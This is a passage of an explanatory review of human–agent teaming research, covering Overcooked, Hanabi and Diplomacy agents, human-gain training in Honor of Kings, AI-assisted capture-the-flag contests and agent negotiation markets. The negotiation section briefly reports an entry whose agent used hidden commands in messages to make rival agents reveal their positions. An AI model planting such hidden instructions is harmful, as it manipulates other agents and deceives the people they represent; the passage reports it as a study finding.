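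Unlike these agents, people can adjust to a partner whose habits they have learned. Jaderberg and colleagues gave two professional games testers many hours to study a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single map, the testers could win consistently. They drew maps of the agents' preferred routes and talked constantly to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. The testers were playing against the agents, but someone who can predict an agent's route well enough to avoid it could also use that knowledge to support the agent or cover the area it leaves open.

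None of the mixed teams had a comparable chance to learn. People in the Capture the Flag tournament played seven games with changing partners. The Pong players spent 18 minutes on shared balls, half of that time competing with their partner, and the developer played three games beside the agents. The Honor of Kings players had the most practice, at least 20 matches of 10 to 20 minutes each, but they switched among three types of agent without knowing which type they had. A study that gave each player one known type of agent and compared their early matches with their later ones would show how much of the gap practice can close.

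## Training agents with people in the loop

A person can learn to play with an agent through practice, but researchers can also train the agent beforehand to play well with people. Most agents in the team games above learned by self-play, which prepares an agent much better for human opponents than for human partners.

### Why self-play makes better opponents than partners

In the decision trees of Carroll and colleagues, a person's unexpected reply helped the agent when the person was an opponent and hurt it when the person was a partner. The size of the effect depends on how often people make such replies. The table uses invented numbers for a game in which the agent moves first and the person replies. With an opponent, it shows the agent's payoff, which the opponent wants to keep low. With a partner, it shows the payoff that both players receive.

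| | Person gives the best reply | Person replies differently | Average if the person replies differently 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent, safe move | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Opponent, risky move | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Partner, ambitious plan | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Partner, simple plan | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |

An agent trained only with players like itself plans as if others will always make their best reply. Against the opponent, it therefore makes the safe move, which guarantees it at least 5, and the opponent's lapses raise its average from 5 to 6.6. With the partner, it chooses the ambitious plan, and the same rate of lapses cuts the joint payoff from 10 to 6. If the partner departs from the plan with probability q, the ambitious plan yields 10 − 10q on average and the simple one 7 − q, so the simple plan is better once q exceeds one third.

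An agent trained with copies of itself can fail to coordinate with a person even when the person makes no mistake. Two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works. The agent settles on one direction during training and collides with a person who prefers the other. More training doesn't solve this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that self-play would not necessarily arrive at the conventions people use, even with unlimited computing power. For example, an agent that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not develop English.

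DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, where players need each other's support, it did poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. For each of five kitchens, they collected about 16 games played by pairs of people. They trained a behavioural clone on half of these games, then trained an agent with the clone as its partner. They trained a second clone on the other half and used it as a simulated partner for testing. Sixty people also each played with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained only with other agents. In the other two, it scored about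 the same as the better of them.

The self-play agents' failures fit the argument. In one kitchen they used only one of two pots, and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. But the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which a clone can't do.

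One simulation by Carroll and colleagues came close to showing synergy. In a kitchen where the two cooks have different access to the pots and ingredients, an agent paired with a clone outscored a pair of agents. The researchers think the agent had failed to learn the clone's role through reinforcement learning. A weaker partner may therefore help if it can do a job the agent never learned well.

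### Training beside a clone

A clone of a human player needs less human data when its designer builds in more knowledge of the game. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) trained a clone on just 376 of his own decisions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. The clone had only 12 numbers to learn, such as the value of playing a playable card, and it chose the same action as Kantack 64% of the time. He then trained a second agent to score well with the clone. In games with 21 people it had not played with before, this agent averaged 16.5 out of 25 points, about 4 more than a leading agent trained without human data.

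Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used about 240,000 online games of Hanabi to train a clone, a model that imitates human players. An agent trained with this clone averaged 23.2 points when playing with it, but only 16.7 with 56 real people. The drop was partly because many of those people were beginners, while the clone played better than the average person in its data. Hu and colleagues also suspect that reinforcement learning finds unusual moves that work with the clone but confuse people.

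Training with a wider variety of simulated partners may reduce this problem. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes an agent that trains with partners from a generative model, with an emphasis on difficult ones. In a complex Overcooked kitchen, the agent scored 38% more with real people than the previous best method. In a simpler kitchen, the two methods did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the maximum score.

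### Holding the agent close to human play

A clone can also serve as an anchor. The agent searches for good moves, but its objective includes a penalty for straying from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced this kind of search, and Bakhtin and colleagues built it into self-play training. Their objective is

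penalised payoff = expected payoff − λ × D

Here D measures how far the agent's move probabilities, p, are from the clone's, c. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves of p × log(p/c). D is zero if the probabilities are identical and large if the agent often plays moves that people almost never play. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Leaving out a term that fades as the search continues, the probabilities that maximise this objective are

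p(move) ∝ c(move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

Suppose people play the usual move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the agent estimates the moves' values as 0.20 and 0.25, respectively. The agent then plays the unusual move 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.01.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, plays Diplomacy without messages. It models players with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, a range that covers both careful and conventional players. It chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it responds strongly to the fairly human play it predicts. On the first turn it uses larger values, so its openings look more like people's.

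The penalty has to stay in place during training. Bakhtin and colleagues tested an agent whose networks started from human data and then trained by self-play without the penalty. Its play drifted away from human play, and it averaged 15% against a mixed pool of agents, compared with 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus.

They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Each player's score depends on the square of the number of supply centres they hold, and an equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

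| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, larger penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, smaller penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained with clones as the other players | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus did clearly better than DORA. Their lead over BRBot could easily be luck, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, because each agent played only 50 games. The larger test against other agents supports the lead, since BRBot averaged 18% there. One likely reason for the lead is that clones blunder more often than the people they imitate, so an agent trained only with clones learns to rely on blunders that real players don't make.

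Diplodocus played for itself against human rivals, though it sometimes cooperated with them. Its results show that human data helps an agent in a game with mixed motives, but they don't measure how well a human–agent team performs.

Hu and colleagues tested the approach with human partners. They used the penalty to build a better model of human players, to train a Hanabi agent beside that model, and to correct the agent's serious errors by search during play. Paired with the same 56 people, this agent averaged 17.2 points, an agent trained beside a plain clone averaged 16.7, and human experts averaged 14.5. The standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so even the agent's lead over the experts is uncertain. The experts' low average came from games with weaker players. Two experts playing together averaged 23.1, against 19.3 for an expert and the agent, probably because experts share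 well-known conventions.

Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The penalised agent averaged 22.2 points and the clone-trained one 21.2 (p = 0.097). The evidence that the penalty improves on ordinary clone training with human partners is therefore still weak.

Both approaches need a lot of recorded play unless someone simplifies the game by hand, as Kantack did. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, used more than 150,000 human games to train an early agent to imitate Diplomacy players, and a new game has no such archive.

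### Feedback during training

Where recorded games are scarce, a person can comment on the agents while they learn. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to prepare salads together in a version of Overcooked. Training paused at most five times so that a person could watch recordings of the agents and say what to change. A language model then turned each comment into an extra reward. For example, when the person said the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, the red chef received a penalty proportional to its distance from the onion.

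Bad advice could do lasting damage, so the system checks the agents' results on the original task after each comment. The new reward gets more weight if the results improve and less if they don't. The weights of older comments also shrink over time.

In a divided kitchen, agents with repeated feedback averaged 103 points, compared with 43 for agents that received feedback only at the start. Without the adjustable weights, the average was 69. Wang and colleagues also simulated a useless adviser, who reported that everything was fine while the agents were failing. Agents with this adviser did only slightly worse than agents with no feedback. These results come from three training runs per method, but the differences are large.

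Writing five comments takes very little of a person's time. However, the agents learned to cook with one another, and nobody tested whether they also became better partners for people. The same procedure could be used to train agents to work with people if someone commented on recordings of an agent playing with a human partner.

When several agents learn at once, it is also hard to know where feedback will help most. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is unclear what feedback people should give, when, and how much, and that their feedback can vary with mood and motivation. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes mapping how the agents' decisions influence one another, then using the map to choose an intervention and predict its effect on the whole group.

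### Reinforcement learning from human gain

The methods described so far train agents to score well with people. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, instead trained agents to help their human teammate achieve personal goals. They again used Honor of Kings, the game in their earlier command study, and asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high "most valuable player" (MVP) score received more votes than winning. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlight moments such as double kills, and collect resources.

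Gao and colleagues tried the obvious method of adding the person's rewards for these goals to the agent's own. The agents followed their simulated teammate around for the whole match and won far fewer games. The researchers attribute this to the agents receiving credit for things the person would have achieved anyway.

Their alternative, reinforcement learning from human gain, has two stages. In the first, the ordinary agent, WuKong, plays alongside a model of a human player without learning. A network learns from these matches to predict how much reward the human will go on to collect from any situation, and this prediction is the baseline.

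In the second stage the baseline stays fixed and the agent learns. After each action, the training system calculates

gain = reward the human went on to collect − baseline

A second network learns the average size of the gain in situations like this one, counting only positive gains. The system then calculates

weight of the update = agent's own advantage + 2 × (gain − expected positive gain)

The agent's own advantage is how much better the match went than predicted, measured by the agent's ordinary objectives. A positive weight makes the agent more likely to repeat the action, and a negative weight less likely.

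Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent leaves a monster for its teammate. The teammate then collects 7 against a baseline of 4, so the gain is 3. The expected positive gain was 2. By giving up the monster, the agent lost 0.5 on its own objectives. The weight is −0.5 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 1.5, so the agent becomes more likely to leave monsters in similar situations, despite its own loss.

The paper is less clear about actions that don't help. Its text describes filtering out actions with no positive gain, whereas its pseudocode applies that filter only to the network that learns the expected gain. The choice makes a large difference in the same example:

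| Reward the teammate collects | Gain | Weight without the filter | Weight if the filter removes the human term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −6.5 | −0.5 |

With the filter, the training oddly discourages slight help more strongly than actual harm. Without it, the method is hard to distinguish in theory from the simple one that failed, because subtracting a prediction that depends only on the situation reduces the noise in this kind of learning but doesn't change the average update. The better results must therefore come from the filter or from practical details of the training.

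Training only with the human model also made the agents worse at winning. Gao and colleagues therefore used only agents in half of the training matches, and in those the agents pursued only their ordinary objectives. An input to the network indicated which kind of match the agent was in. The agent also received a summary of its teammate's recent play so that it could adapt to different players. The second stage took 40 hours on 288 graphics processors and nearly 50,000 processor cores. No live person took part in the training, but building the human model required recorded games.

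### What the help cost

The same 30 people, half of them in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. Their teammates were either four ordinary agents or four of the new ones, and they did not know which. Their opponents were always four ordinary agents and the human model.

| | Top 1%, ordinary agents | Top 1%, new agents | Top 30%, ordinary agents | Top 30%, new agents |
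|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlight moments | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Resources collected | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Overall rating of the agents (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

The new agents improved results on every personal goal but lowered the win rate in both groups. Gao and colleagues give no margins of error for the win rates. Each of the four rates corresponds to a whole number of wins in 150 matches, which is how many each would cover if the matches were split evenly. If each rate is based on 150 matches, the combined fall of 4.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 3. The fall could be due to chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the new agents probably do win slightly less often.

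Some of the personal gains are transfers within the team. When an agent leaves a monster for its human teammate, the human's total rises and the agent's falls. A better MVP score therefore doesn't mean that the person plays better or that the team is stronger. The study also had no all-human or all-agent team, so it can't show augmentation or synergy in winning.

Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the drop in win rate by having the agents help with personal goals only when they estimate that the team is far enough ahead. In simulation, raising this threshold increased the win rate but reduced how much the agents helped. The researchers didn't test this with people.

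### What people prefer and what scores best

Players rated the new agents much higher even though they won less often with them. They received $2 for each win, so the lower win rate cost them only about ten cents a match. People might choose differently in a tournament.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined the same conflict more closely in an experiment without opponents. Each of 287 people steered a marker around a circular field to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. An agent did the same, and the two shared a score. Each person tried two of five agents, said which they preferred, and repeated this with a different number of targets.

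The "Ignorant" agent planned the best route for itself and ignored what the person was doing. The "Omit" agent used the same planning method but skipped any target the person was about to catch.

| | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | Ignorant highest, Omit close behind | Omit slightly ahead, not significantly |
| Ignorant chosen over the other agent | 20% of the time | 23% of the time |
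| Omit chosen over the other agent | 65% of the time | 62% of the time |

An agent can therefore be much more popular with almost no drop in the team's score. Omit lost some points of its own, but the person gained about as many.

The difference between the person's score and the agent's predicted which agent people chose, while neither score alone predicted much. People disliked falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute. However, equal scores don't seem to be enough. A "Delay" agent played like Omit but paused after each catch to avoid outscoring the person, and people chose it only 50% to 54% of the time. People may care more about being able to pursue a target without losing it to the agent than about the final gap in scores.

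The researchers paid every player a flat $5 regardless of team score, and the preference for considerate agents might weaken if pay depended on it.

People also like to influence what a partner does. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained Overcooked agents with extra rewards for delivering soup, filling pots and plating dishes. The size of each reward, which could be negative, changed at random from game to game, and the agent could see it. After training, a player can set these values to encourage or discourage each activity. Participants found the agents more effective and more enjoyable when they could set the values. The method needs no human data, because the random rewards expose the agent to partners with many habits. However, a designer has to choose activities that players will understand.

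### Real partners and real opponents

| Method | Human contribution to training | People on the agent's side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training beside a clone (Carroll and colleagues; Kantack) | A few hundred decisions or about eight games per kitchen | 60 in Overcooked, 21 in Hanabi | None |
| Learning held close to human play, Hanabi (Hu and colleagues) | About 240,000 games | 56, plus experts in repeated games | None |
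| Learning held close to human play, Diplomacy (Bakhtin and colleagues) | A large set of human games | None, only temporary allies | Six people per game |
| Comments during training (Wang and colleagues) | Up to five comments | None | None |
| Human gain (Gao and colleagues) | Recorded games and a survey | 30 | A fixed team of programs |
| Adjustable rewards (McDonald and Gonzalez) | None | 59 in the first experiment | None |

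None of these tests put a person and an agent trained on human play on the same team against human opponents. The Capture the Flag tournament had people on both teams, but its agents had learned without human data.

The lack of a test against human opponents matters most for the agents trained on human gain, because they faced only programs that didn't change from match to match. Human opponents who noticed four agents supporting one player could attack wherever that player wasn't, and the drop in win rate might be larger. Alternatively, an agent that anticipates its human teammate may also anticipate human opponents better than a self-play agent does, as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy, and the drop might disappear.

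## Handing whole tasks to agents: security contests and bargaining

Agents trained to suit human partners normally share the play with them, but a person can also hand over the whole task by telling the agent what they want and leaving it to play. The person can then help only by giving good instructions, supplying information the agent lacks, or stepping in at the right moment.

### A live security contest

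Tang and colleagues observed a capture-the-flag contest with 95 competitors. Its 17 challenges were new, so neither people nor language models could have seen published solutions. Nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, six medium ones 500 each and two hard ones 1,000 each, for a total of 7,700.

The researchers studied 41 of the competitors, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a chat assistant that offered three of Anthropic's Claude models. Thirty-eight of these competitors exchanged 2,299 messages with it.

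The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. They paired four agent programs with each of the three models available in the assistant and gave each of the 12 configurations up to three attempts per challenge. The best configuration solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees.

That agent reached its score after about four hours of running time, but its average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17. The four hours therefore probably exclude most of the time it spent on the five challenges it failed.

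Agents' scores when working alone depended heavily on the program and model used. With Sonnet 4.5, the best program scored 4,900 points and the worst scored 900. The best program scored only 1,100 with the weakest model.

### What held the people back

Tang and colleagues conclude that people often limited their teams' results by giving poor instructions and too little context. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in a whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this".

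Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with less. Strong players told the assistant what they suspected and had already observed, while weaker players gave it much less context. The assistant refused some requests on safety grounds, and 91% of these refusals were in conversations with AI novices.

People rarely questioned the assistant's suggestions. They rejected fewer than 1% of its commands after reviewing them, and typically replied with the result 23 seconds after receiving a command. The challenge author read some of the conversations and thought these players were doing little more than passing commands and results between the assistant and the computer. A person in that role mainly adds delay, since an agent with the right tools can run the commands itself.

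High-scoring teams tended to give the assistant whole challenges early on, then split the remaining work into smaller parts. Lower-scoring teams handed over larger tasks as time passed. Tang and colleagues suggest that the stronger teams collected the easy points first, then put more of their own effort into what was left.

Some weak players kept asking the assistant to solve the same challenge again, which the researchers compare to playing a slot machine. They report that this succeeded 13% of the time, against 27% for novices overall. But their appendix defines the 13% as the share of cases that ended in failure, which would mean nearly the opposite, so it is unclear whether the figures show that repeated requests were a poor strategy.

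### How much did expertise matter?

The highest scorers generally knew a lot about both security and AI. Experience in previous contests mattered less, as eight of the ten best individuals had attended two or fewer. Among people with little security knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those who knew little about either, 85% solved at most one challenge.

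These percentages are hard to reconcile with the number of participants. The 64% and a related figure of 91% fit a group of 11 people, but the published totals allow for at most three people with low security expertise and high AI expertise. The researchers may have grouped people differently for the percentages than for the totals.

The study measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so people with high numbers had practised security as well as prompting. The results fit the idea that skill with AI can make up for missing security knowledge, but they can't separate the effects of AI skill from those of security knowledge.

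One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects kept asking the assistant to explain things and used the answers in later requests. They finished second among the players with no experience and said their main limitation was not knowing what to ask. Comparing final scores doesn't measure what this participant learned during the contest.

### Missing arms and unequal tools

The contest can't show how much the assistant helped, because no group played without AI. Participants also chose to join the study, and may have differed from the other 54 competitors in skill or interest in AI. Comparing participants who used the assistant more with those who used it less wouldn't isolate its effect either, since people may ask for more help when they are stuck.

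The comparison with autonomous agents has a different problem, because the agents that outscored most human teams had better tools as well as no human to slow them down. Tang and colleagues designed the assistant to support people rather than to solve challenges automatically, whereas the best agents could install tools and operate a computer directly. Poor prompting may explain part of the gap, but so may the need for people to copy commands back and forth.

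A better test would give the agent the same tools and budget whether or not a person steered it, and would randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

### Does a little steering help?

Tang and colleagues still recommend keeping a person involved, because agents and people struggled with different challenges. The agents had a lower success rate than human teams in reverse engineering (working out what a program does) but did better in the other categories. Agents also repeated failed approaches or used up their budgets on problems with their own computing environment.

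The researchers asked the best agent's developers to guide it through another attempt at the five tasks it had failed, a method they call "pair hacking". The developers watched its progress and intervened occasionally. In one case, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to get around a missing feature of its environment. A person with relevant experience told it to change approach, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look more widely.

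The guided agent solved two of the five challenges. This raised the score from the 4,900 the agent had earned alone to 5,700, enough for first place. At face value, the team outscored its stronger member if the developers alone would have scored less than 4,900.

However, retrying only the failed challenges can raise a score but never lower it. If one more attempt without help had, say, a 20% chance of solving each of the five challenges (an invented number), the agent would have solved at least two of them 26% of the time. A fair comparison would give the agent the same number of extra attempts alone.

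Luck is a less likely explanation for the blocked file, since the agent couldn't have downloaded it however often it tried. But its developers could have removed that obstacle beforehand. If a person has to fix the same fault in every contest, the fix may belong in the agent's design. Recognising a new kind of dead end is harder to automate. The developers also knew their agent far better than a typical player would.

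### Other contests with AI entrants

Hack The Box, a security training platform, held an AI vs Humans contest with 20 challenges in 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that 403 teams registered, and 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one challenge. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of all registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge. Four of seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so most of the contest was too easy to separate the strongest entrants.

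Agents did less well in a harder contest, Cyber Apocalypse, which had 62 challenges and 8,129 teams. An agent called CAI solved 20 challenges and ranked 859th, which put it in about the top 11% but behind hundreds of human teams. Another agent, run by Palisade Research, solved five and ranked 2,496th.

CAI's developer, Alias Robotics, goes further in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), arguing that five contests, including Cyber Apocalypse, show this format has become "a solved game" for well-designed agents. Some of CAI's other results are impressive. It won Neurogrid, a contest for AI agents, with 41 of 45 flags, and reached 10,000 points 37% faster than elite human teams in a contest on industrial systems. But Neurogrid had no human division, and CAI's rank of 859th in Cyber Apocalypse hardly supports the claim. These agents ran on 2025 models, so agents using newer models would probably do better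 in the harder contest.

*CAI* (2025) describes the agent's entry in AI vs Humans as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision, so this "AI team" was a human–agent team in which the person did very little. The contest separated human teams from AI teams but didn't measure what the supervision added. To measure that, the organisers would have to record each intervention and also have the same agent compete unsupervised.

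### Advice or delegation in bargaining

The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues compares different degrees of control more closely. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, one with the Advisor, one with the Coach and one with the Delegate. All three assistants used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the assistant on any turn, but once they handed a turn to the Delegate, they could not veto its action.

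The researchers measured surplus, the value that players gain through trade, as a share of the greatest total possible in that game.

| Groups | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|
| Three people without AI | 0.537 |
| Access to the Advisor | about 0.543 |
| Access to the Coach | about 0.563 |
| Access to the Delegate | about 0.621 |
| Three agents | 0.595 |

The Delegate groups gained 0.084 over groups without AI (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons). They were also 0.026 above the groups of three agents, which would be synergy. But the 0.026 lead could easily be chance, given that the standard error of the 0.084 gain is 0.040.

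The groups without AI came from an earlier study with the same recruitment rules, pay and interface. Because participants weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI, other differences between the two studies could have affected the estimated gains. The comparison among the three types of help doesn't have this weakness, since every group tried all three.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Players who received an Advisor's proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the Coach, only 30.5% changed their offer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which introduced the game, found that people seem to follow unwritten fairness rules, as they often prefer to swap equal numbers of chips even when an uneven trade would benefit both sides more.

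The filter explains little of the gap in surplus per trade, which would have shrunk by less than a fifth if the Advisor's offers had been as good as the Delegate's. Accepted offers made with the Advisor's help created 3.20 points of surplus on average, against 3.29 for offers made by the Delegate, and there were almost equally many of each. The difference was larger for offers people made by themselves, which created 2.68 points in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games.

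Good offers from the Delegate may have encouraged other players to propose better trades. Strong bargainers may also have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this second explanation, and note that players who never used the Advisor gained nothing from its presence in the game. Time pressure may have mattered too, because the model took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. This left players less time to consider advice but didn't affect those who had delegated.

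When asked which type of help they would want next time, 44% of participants chose the Advisor and only 19% chose the Delegate. They hadn't been told in the instructions that the agent was better than people at this game, so keeping control was a reasonable choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest a version of the Delegate that waits a few seconds for a veto. Testing it would show whether people can keep some control without losing the gain.

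### Writing instructions for a negotiator

People can also make their whole contribution before the game starts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, which all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer.

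The researchers used another model to score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more per deal. Which style is better depends on both effects. Suppose, for example, that a sale creates 40 points to divide and a failed negotiation gives both sides nothing. A warm agent that closes 90% of its sales and keeps 18 points from each averages 16.2 points per negotiation. A dominant agent that closes 60% and keeps 25 averages 15.

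The overall winner's instructions made the agent prepare at length before negotiating and protect its plans from the other side. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for the total value it created and for the share it kept. The entry that kept the most value for itself used messages with hidden commands to make other agents reveal their positions. Its counterparts rated it among the worst to deal with, which lowered its overall rank. A person might have noticed the trick, but no people took part once negotiations began.

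The competition shows that instructions can make a large difference when every agent uses the same model. It doesn't measure augmentation or synergy, because people didn't negotiate the same cases themselves and there was no baseline agent with standard instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate against the agents, but left human–agent teams to future work.

In a market with real goods, instructions mattered less. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees told an agent in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. In parallel versions of the market, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was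 $12.

People hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had one model in one mixed market and the other model in another, 11 preferred their result with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The negotiation competition may have turned out differently because its entrants put more effort into their instructions, which they could test and revise, whereas these employees answered questions for less than ten minutes. The competition also couldn't show how much the model matters, because everyone had the same one.

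An agent also needs to know what its user values. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later market in which agents swapped books for people after learning their tastes from a five-minute chat. When an agent and its user ranked the same ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users' tastes, not because they traded badly. Security players who gave their assistant too little context had a similar problem, but wrong answers are easier to detect in a contest that rejects incorrect flags.

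### Why a user might mislead their own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, prove that users can sometimes do better by misstating their aims to an agent that pursues whatever aims they give it. In their model, each user tells their agent how much different outcomes are worth to them, and the agents play the game for them. The agents play the same game many times and learn to minimise regret, meaning that over time each does about as well as the best single action would have done against the others' play.

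In one example, two firms decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total production, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If a firm reports a cost of x₁ and its rival reports x₂, its agent settles on producing

quantity = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁) / 3

The firm's actual profit still depends on its true cost:

profit = quantity × (price − 1/2)

| Costs reported to the agents | Production of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
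|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2, the truth | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 the truth | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 = 0.020 | 1/50 = 0.020 |

Firm 1 understates its cost to its agent, which then produces more than the firm's true cost would justify. The rival's agent learns to respond by cutting production from 1/6 to 1/8, which keeps the price from falling as far. Firm 1 gains only because of this cut. If the rival had kept producing 1/6, firm 1's profit would have dropped to about 0.021.

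The user understands how the other agent learns, which its own agent does not. Firm 1 earns 12.5% more by misreporting to its agent than by telling it the truth. But firm 2 has the same incentive, and when each firm's report is the best response to the other's, both earn less than if they had been honest.

Auctions can create the same temptation. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding for themselves can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) simulates repeated auctions in which agents bid for two users, who value the item at 0.4 and 0.5. If both users are honest with their agents, the first always loses. If the first user instead reports a value of 1, their agent wins practically every auction at an average price of about 0.27, for an average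 gain of about 0.13.

The price is so low because the other agent loses whatever it bids, so it never learns to prefer 0.5 to a lower bid. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the losing agent's bids rise to its user's value, and users do best by telling their own agents their true values. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes another remedy, which is to add some randomness to the auction so that agents learn to bid the value their users report.

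These results depend on agents that learn over many rounds. A language model haggling once over a bicycle has no time to learn how its counterpart responds, so its user would need another way to influence the other side. The sellers in Project Deal who asked for aggressive bargaining earned about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices, and their items may have been worth more. An experimenter could test whether overstating a price to one's own agent earns a seller more by randomly varying the stated price for the same item.

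### When every side has an agent

In a zero-sum game, two sides can't both gain from having better agents. If the agents help both sides equally, the benefits cancel out, as they may in correspondence chess.

The gains from misleading one's own agent can also cancel out when both players do it. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with opposing interests in which one player earns 1/5 on average when both are honest and could earn 1/3 by being the only one to misreport. Once both players have chosen their best misreports, each earns the same as if both had been honest. They prove that this holds for all two-player games of this type with two actions each, including zero-sum games in which neither player has a single best action.

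Bargaining allows more outcomes because the total payoff can change. In the chip game, three agents realised more of the possible surplus than three people did, so a group can gain when everyone delegates. The two firms both lose when each misleads its agent. But in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users gain by misreporting, because their agents reach an outcome they would never have reached with honest reports.

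Users may also gain together at someone else's expense. In a simulated auction for two advertising spaces, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value when the bidders reported honestly. When both bidders chose their reports strategically, the auctioneer's share fell to 11%, although the bidders had made no agreement. Researchers who measured only the bidders' results would count this as a success for both.

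Separate agents can also hinder each other when their users would benefit from cooperation. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. The users were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether real people would notice the problems and step in.

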